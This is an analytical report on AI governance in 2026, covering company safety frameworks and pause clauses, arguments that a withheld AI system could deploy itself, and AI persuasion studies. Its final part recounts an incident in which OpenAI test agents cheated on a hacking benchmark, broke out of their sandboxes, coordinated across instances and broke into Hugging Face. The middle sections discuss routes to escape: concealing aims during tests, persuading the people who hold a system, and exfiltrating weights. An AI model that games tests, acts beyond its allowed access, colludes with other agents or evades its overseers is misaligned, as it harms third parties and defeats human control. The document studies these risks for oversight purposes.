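The fourth layer may be the most useful, because it lets bad news bypass the company's executives. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of independent directors might have taken those warnings more seriously if the staff had been able to reach it.

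Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

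All six companies are American. Moonshot AI made no promise under the Accord and published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks. Around the time of the signing, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An agreement with China would have been the most direct way to deal with rivals that American law can't reach.

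## Company promises to hold back, and their clauses about rivals

The White House Accord did not specify when a company should withhold a model. Several developers had already written their own rules for that decision, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

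A company's framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold needs particular safeguards. The company promises that if it can't provide them, it will withhold the model, stop training stronger ones, or both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written clauses about what they may do if a rival is less careful.

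### From a threshold to a pause

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force from May 2025 to February 2026 had four main steps:

1. Anthropic tested a model thoroughly if it was well ahead of the last one tested. That meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training.
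2. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it.
3. It then had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that its security could stop most thieves from taking the weights.
4. If it couldn't show this, Anthropic promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling". Its chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve temporary measures if these gave the same level of assurance.

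The second step matters most when tests are inconclusive, because it puts the burden of proof on the company. Under this policy, Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. The rule led to better filters, but Anthropic never paused sales of the models.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's policy always had an exception for rivals, but the exception broadened in later versions, according to Williams and Freund. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

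This exception was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself in its opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. The company now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to keep its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the weights.

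Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. That left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

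Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

People dispute whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had earlier recommended that such policies include escape clauses. Karnofsky (2026) concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, but points out that the company could always revise the policy. In the comments, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another commenter noted that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when it went public.

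The critics have the stronger argument, because the 2024 policy put an apparently firm commitment on its first page and the exception only in a footnote. But Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, so they saw the rewrite mostly as making the policy more honest.

### What each company may now do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still the current version in early December. It promises delay in two situations, and both concern only "highly capable" models:

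- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument about its own. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

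Neither promise covers a situation in which at least one competitor is close behind and careless, which may be the most likely one. A single careless company is enough to cancel the second promise. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five would be is only about one in three.

Anthropic may go ahead in that situation. But if it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies its decision partly by what others are doing, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also explain how that comparison affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead, and how it has tried to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the published risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members own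 no shares in the company.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If a rival develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

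Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves more to the company's judgement. An internal body reviews the case for releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level". The company may take into account that an equivalent model with weaker protections is already public. In the February 2025 version, the company also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to announce when it was relying on a rival's behaviour.

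All three companies signed the Seoul pledge, which commits them in extreme cases to hold back a system regardless of what their rivals do. However, the pledge lets each company set its own risk thresholds, so a company could take its rivals into account when setting them.

### A company with a two-month lead

Suppose a company finds that its new model is dangerous and that its safeguards are inadequate. Its nearest rival is two months behind. When the two months are up, the rival releases an equivalent model. The three frameworks would lead to roughly these results:

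| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | Must delay if the model is "highly capable" and no rival will have one "soon" | Must not deploy without the required safeguards | Must not release without internal approval |
| The rival has strong safeguards | Must at least match them before going ahead, if all other competitors are careful too | Its requirements stay the same | Has little new reason to release |
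| The rival has weak safeguards | May go ahead, but must publish its reasons | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | May count its own release as adding less risk |

Anthropic's promise might never apply in this example. The policy doesn't define "soon", and two months could easily count as soon by any ordinary definition, in which case Anthropic would have no duty to use its lead. Anthropic would also have to know how far behind its rivals were. Outsiders needed months of testing to estimate its lead with Mythos Preview, and the estimates still had wide margins of error.

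The kind of danger also matters, because Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In the policy's example, if a normal year's improvement equals the gain from nine times the effective compute, a year at double speed equals the gain from 81 times (9 × 9).

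A model dangerous only because of its skill at hacking wouldn't qualify. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment. So when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it went beyond what its policy required. Five days earlier, it had added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

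On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had said the day before, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible, but they make it unclear whether Anthropic now has, or will "imminently" have, a highly capable model.

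Outside experts also found the question difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

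### Whether clauses about rivals are a good idea

Anthropic defends such clauses by arguing that a company that stops alone gives its market to developers with weaker protections and loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. Williams and Freund add that a strict promise can also distort a company's judgement. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a ruinous pause, the company has a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. A company that can go ahead anyway can be more candid about the danger.

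The loss of influence may be smaller than Anthropic suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic improves its rivals' behaviour by setting an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. A company that fell a few months behind would therefore keep some of its influence.

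The main argument against the clauses is that every company can cite the others to justify a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's version as a commitment to safety only when Anthropic is in the lead. If the leader can cite a close follower and the follower can cite the leader, both may release dangerous models without breaking their own rules, and each may sincerely believe it is only responding to the other.

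OpenAI's conditions limit this. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, most companies are at 8, and one careless company releases a model at 2. OpenAI could lower its safeguards towards 2 but would have to stay above it. If all the other companies had the same rule, they would also stay above 2, but the careless company could still lead them to drop most of the way there.

The condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, especially when the danger is misalignment, because each misaligned system adds its own risk. A company that relies on a rival's release should therefore have to show that the rival's model has already made the same danger available.

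Companies could also publish more. If Anthropic justified a decision by citing its rivals, its fullest explanation would come in a risk report, and it publishes those only every three to six months. It must analyse a significantly more capable model when it releases the model, which is late for anyone who wants to object. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board to approve any release above a certain capability level, whether or not the company cites its rivals.

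### Pausing together

Rival AI companies could agree in advance to stop together, so that none has to stop while the others continue. Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work of their own. They all study the danger and resume only once they have adequate precautions.

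Under the scheme, a company would lose less by reporting a danger, since it wouldn't be the only one to stop. But a developer outside the scheme could catch up during the pause, and members could secretly continue. Members that are behind might also have a reason to exaggerate a danger, because a pause would hold the leader back.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to keep products off the market could count as such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement limited to a specific, tested danger would be easier to defend than a general slowdown, but companies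 might not want to risk a court case.

Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of their scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other to pause, or each agree to pause when a shared auditor finds a danger. The fourth version is a law requiring them to pause. This largely solves the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal.

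Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an attempt to get some of the benefit of an agreement without having one. If every developer made that promise, none would gain by being the only careless one. However, the promise takes effect only once the others are careful, so every company could make it and then wait for another to become careful first.

### Pausing as a signal

A company could instead pause alone and in public, to convince others that the danger is real. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is too expensive for someone who doesn't mean it. A warning of catastrophe is harder to dismiss if the AI company gives up billions of dollars in revenue than if it keeps selling its product. Williams and Freund think a pause could have pushed governments and other companies to act, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk won't have the same effect if the company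 releases the model anyway.

A pause is stronger evidence of danger when the company gives up a lot by pausing. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is seriously dangerous. They also think the company would be 50% likely to pause if the model was dangerous, and only 5% likely if it wasn't. If the company pauses, they should raise their estimate to 71%. But if the company had little to lose, and might pause for publicity 40% of the time even when the model wasn't dangerous, they should raise it only to 24%.

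This is one reason withholding GPT-2, which cost OpenAI little, was a poor signal. Even a very costly pause could arouse suspicion, for instance that the company was in financial trouble or wanted regulations to protect its lead.

A company that withholds a model would also need to show evidence that the model is dangerous. If it said only that its safety methods were inadequate, governments would not know what had gone wrong, and rivals could claim that their own methods were better. The company would be more persuasive if it showed what the model did, which fixes failed, and why other companies' models probably have the same problem. Some of this evidence might help a rival build the dangerous capability, so the company could show the details privately to a body such as AISI and ask that body to publish its conclusions.

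The company could also spend its two-month lead trying to fix the model before announcing an open-ended pause. It would risk little by waiting at first, and a record of failed repairs would strengthen its case for pausing. After that, it would lose customers, staff and money for safety research with every further month. If the pause failed as a signal, the company would have weakened itself while its rivals carried on.

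No leading developer has tried an open-ended pause on all its work. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic took two smaller steps. It delayed a training run by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the release pause.

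## The argument that a capable system would deploy itself

The companies' safety frameworks assume that a withheld model stays withheld until its developer decides to release it. Critics expect that a system much more capable than its developers would escape or get people to release it.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky began testing a simple version of this idea in 2002. People kept suggesting that developers could seal a powerful AI inside a computer and communicate with it only by text until they were sure it was safe. He replied that an AI well beyond human intelligence would talk somebody into letting it out. When people insisted that nothing it typed could change their minds, he offered to play the AI.

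After two games, Yudkowsky published rules. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in private for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but may lie and promise anything within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one. The gatekeeper must keep talking but doesn't have to be reasonable, and can refuse every argument or drop out of character. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

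In March 2002, Nathan Russell stood to receive $10 if he kept the AI in for the whole game, and in July, David McFadzean stood to receive $20. Both let it out. Yudkowsky later played three more games with thousands of dollars at stake. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. To find out whether the second win was luck, Tuxedage then played the AI against the two people who bid the most for a game, and lost both times. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The stakes were $300 to play and $750 if the AI won. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of a defeat.

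Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read one and say they would have resisted, but this also means nobody can check whether the winning arguments would work on a real gatekeeper. A gatekeeper might have given in because only $10 was at stake, or because they wanted other people to take the danger seriously. The gatekeeper who lost the first high-stakes game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky lost the two games that followed, which fits that explanation.

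The games count against the claim that nobody who has firmly made up their mind can be persuaded to change it. A human player persuaded people to do so several times in a few hours, without anything real to offer. A real keeper would have far more to lose by giving in, but a real AI system could have months to make its case and could offer things people want.

### Four premises

The games test only whether one person can persuade another by text. The general argument for self-deployment has four premises:

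1. The system has aims that wider deployment would serve.
2. It understands its situation, including the fact that its developer is withholding it and how the developer makes that decision.
3. It can predict what its keepers will do and counter it.
4. Its keepers want things that it can offer.

If all four are true, the developer's decision becomes a contest that the system will probably win sooner or later.

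The fourth premise is hardly in doubt, because a company trains a model to use or sell it. The second is also fairly likely to be true. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and companies publish their rules for releasing models, so a model trained on web text may well have learned them. Most of the disagreement is about the system's aims and its ability to achieve them.

The system's aims don't have to be hostile. A system whose only aim was to cure diseases could cure more of them if hospitals everywhere used it. It would still be misaligned if it worked against its developer's decision to withhold it.

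### Instrumental convergence

The usual argument for the first premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final aims have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea along with Steve Omohundro, lists survival, keeping one's present aims, gaining resources, improving one's abilities and developing better technology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

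A developer that withholds a system may also retrain it, delete it or run only a few copies. Any of these could make the system less able to achieve an aim in the outside world. If instrumental convergence is true, people can therefore expect a withheld system to have a motive for wider deployment, even if they don't know its final aim.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much of his time and probably fail. Likewise, a system whose only aim was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources.

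Gallow tests the idea by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. If it has two options with different consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, keeps its present desires or gives it more choices later. In one of his examples, the agent has three options that differ in how much they leave to chance, and its probabilities of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each.

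He finds no general tendency towards survival or gathering resources. A tendency to seek more choices later might favour an escape attempt by a withheld system, but a tendency to leave less to chance would count against it, since the attempt would be very uncertain.

Retraining is an obvious response when a model fails its safety tests, so it matters whether an agent would resist a change to its aims. Gallow thinks an agent with random desires would have some tendency to resist. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues, by contrast, that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without protecting its current aims.

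Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the case for convergence mathematically in 2021. Their theorem concerns an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. In a much simplified version, the agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being shut down. If nobody knows how the agent ranks the ten, the chance that it ranks shutdown first is one in ten, so most possible agents would avoid shutdown.

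Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, answers with a thought experiment in which designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and there are nine others, the same reasoning gives a 99% chance that the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland. Either this is a very easy way to make AI safe or, more plausibly, counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

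Thorstad also points out that agents usually care about more than one thing. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He thinks language models may have similar scruples. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds.

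GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what a much stronger agent would do. As Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it.

He also argues mainly against a more extreme claim than self-deployment requires. He doubts that AI agents would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. To deploy itself, a system only has to want wider use enough to get around one company's decision. Many people who would never rob a bank have exaggerated in a job interview, and for an AI system, appearing safer in a test than it really is could be a similarly small step.

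In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of convergence. He treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and how probable it can make them. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, the agent has good reason to choose it, whatever its aims. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so judging which option gives more power requires knowing something about the agent's aims.

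The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most agents would find that tempting, because it would let them bring about almost any outcome they liked. Tarsney thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do in a world with many powerful actors, where a bid for power is risky and usually fails.

The first premise depends on the third, because a system's motive to act depends on its chance of success. Suppose a system rates staying withheld at 20 out of 100, a successful escape at 90, and getting caught and deleted at 0. Trying to escape is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 22%. With the same aims, the system would behave well if its chance were 5% and try to escape if it were 50%. A developer therefore can't conclude from a weaker model's good behaviour that a stronger model with the same aims will also behave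 well.

### Four routes to release

*Beware delaying public deployment* names four reasons why a developer would struggle to keep a misaligned superhuman system from the public. They differ in who would actually release it:

| Route | Who releases the system | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It appears safe in tests | The developer, which believes the tests | The system's ability to hide its aims |
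| It wins the dispute over its own release | The developer, after an argument inside or outside the company | The system's influence over people |
| It is too useful to forgo while rivals are close | The developer, under commercial or national pressure | The system's value to its users |
| Exfiltration | The system itself, or a thief | Weak security |

Only exfiltration involves a break-out. In the other three cases, people with the authority to release the system do so, and computer security would not stop them.

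If a system hides its aims well enough to pass the tests, its developer will release it without realizing that the policy of withholding has failed. The developer's records would look the same as if the system were safe.

Commercial or national pressure could lead a developer to release even a passive tool with no aims. This is the objection about rivals again. It becomes self-deployment only if the system helps create the pressure, for example by deliberately making the people in charge of it depend on it. Theft of the weights doesn't require the system to have aims either.

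A person whose job is to test a system can end up taking its side, even when the system is much weaker than today's. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. After long conversations with it, he publicly claimed that it was sentient. This is not evidence that LaMDA had any aims or was trying to win him over.

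If any of the four routes is likely to succeed, deciding after training whether to withhold the system may be too late. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests in a footnote that a model too risky to deploy might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

### Whether a clever system could defeat an institution

A system cleverer than a company's staff would not automatically have power over the company. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, although their biology has barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep using AI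 as one of those tools, so they compare an AI system with people who use AI, and doubt that the system would be meaningfully more capable.

They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely and want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering and computer security. A system should have access only to what it needs for its task. Monitors should watch for unexpected behaviour, and automatic circuit breakers should halt the system if it crosses a set limit.

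This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence alone would get a system out. The company owns the computers and passwords, and its staff decide which of them the system may use. But a company that uses a withheld model for its own research has reasons to give it a lot of access. The comparison with people who have AI to help them is also less reassuring here, because the withheld model may be the company's strongest. Staff would then have to rely on a weaker model or on another copy of the one they don't trust.

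Institutions can also be easier or harder to persuade than a single gatekeeper, depending on who has to agree. Yudkowsky's rules give one person sole power to release the AI, though he suggests trying a committee. Suppose ten people each have an independent 20% chance of giving in. The chance of release is 89% if any one of them can release the system, and about one in ten million if all ten have to agree.

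The second figure is far too optimistic for a real company, because colleagues influence one another and often defer to the same boss. Requiring several people to approve a release still helps a lot when the danger is persuasion. It helps much less if the system can fool the safety tests, because all ten would see the same misleading results.

Much also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a system had a 1% chance of getting out each week and could keep trying, it would have a 41% chance of success within a year. If there were also a 10% chance each week that its keepers would catch it and shut it down for good, the chance that it would ever get out would be about 9%. A system might wait for a better opportunity, so keepers also need ways to discover its aims before it acts on them. And a company under commercial pressure might patch the hole and keep using the system instead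 of shutting it down.

### How persuasive current systems are

Persuasion is the best-measured part of the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Researchers have tested how well AI changes people's opinions, but they haven't tested this exact prediction.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers compared the change with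 the result of a chat about something unrelated:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems.

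The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made an AI system write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

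A developer could use this result by limiting the length and speed of a withheld model's messages to the people who decide on its release, and by having somebody else check the model's claims. It couldn't easily do the same for staff who use the model all day to write code, because they use it for its speed.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

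These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation may be enough to win a vote held the same day, but a system that needed its keepers' support for months would have to keep talking to them.

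Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act may also take different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI system made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who already did.

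That second group is more like the staff of an AI company. Many employees already have reasons to want a release, including their salaries, their shares and a belief that the product will help people. A system would not have to persuade them to act against their own interests, so it could still secure its release even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and neither set of experiments shows that AI can get a trained safety team to approve a system it believes could cause a catastrophe.

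There is also little sign of such large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of them in real-world use, although any political campaign can use these models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks current systems probably don't out-persuade professionals outside the lab.

One likely reason is that the researchers paid participants for their attention. The median conversation in the debating experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. Getting attention is less of an obstacle for a system inside a company, because the staff have to talk to it to test and use it.

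### When the argument begins to apply

*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that a system needs more capability to take over the world from inside a company than after a public release. Inside, it has fewer copies, fewer contacts and less access to money and computers. Withholding could therefore prevent a disaster if a system would be catastrophic once released but can't do the same damage from inside the company.

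The essay argues that this probably wouldn't work in practice. A system could get released by passing its tests or winning an argument for its release, or it could get its weights out of the company. It could then take over from outside, without having to overpower anyone from inside the company. Any system able to take over after release would probably be broadly superhuman, according to the essay, and therefore good enough at one of these to get out.

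This reasoning is persuasive for a system that is better than people at nearly everything, but much less so for one that is dangerous because of a particular skill. A model could be excellent at breaking into computers, and disastrous in the hands of criminals, without being able to manage a dispute among executives. Such a model might still escape, but its developer would have less reason to fear escape routes that depend on understanding people.

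The four routes therefore start to matter at different levels of capability. Pressure from rivals already matters, because it requires only a valuable product. Hiding dangerous aims in tests requires a system that has such aims and can conceal them consistently, even in tests it doesn't recognise as tests. Winning a dispute over release probably requires more persuasive ability than the persuasion experiments have measured, since the system would have to influence many informed people over weeks while some of them watched for manipulation.

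The full argument starts to apply once a system can carry out a hidden plan for weeks while its keepers watch for one, and can expect to succeed often enough to justify the risk. This requires far less ability than taking over the world from inside a company. No persuasion experiment has demonstrated this level of ability, but those experiments tested single conversations and so couldn't have detected it.

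The level of capability a system would need to deploy itself also depends on how well it is guarded. A company that lets one executive approve a release, gives its model wide access and relies on a single set of tests could lose control to a much weaker system than a company with separate approvals and close monitoring could. Exfiltration requires the least understanding of people, and OpenAI's models already showed some of the technical skills it needs when they broke out of a test in July 2026.

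## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. About 95% of them ran a research model that OpenAI had never released. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with stronger safeguards. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

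### How the agents got out

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents got out of the sandbox through a shared internal service that let them install software.

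Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and some agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the shared service, where other agents found it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later reconstructed what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

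The agents used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials that were already exposed online. The next day, agents combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. About 700 agents eventually took part. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

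### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | An alert led OpenAI staff to the test, but they advised that it could continue |
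| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the service, rebuilt it and restarted testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

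Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI discovered what had happened partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had stolen them.

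When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did receive an internal alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, but that alert came from the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the company to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

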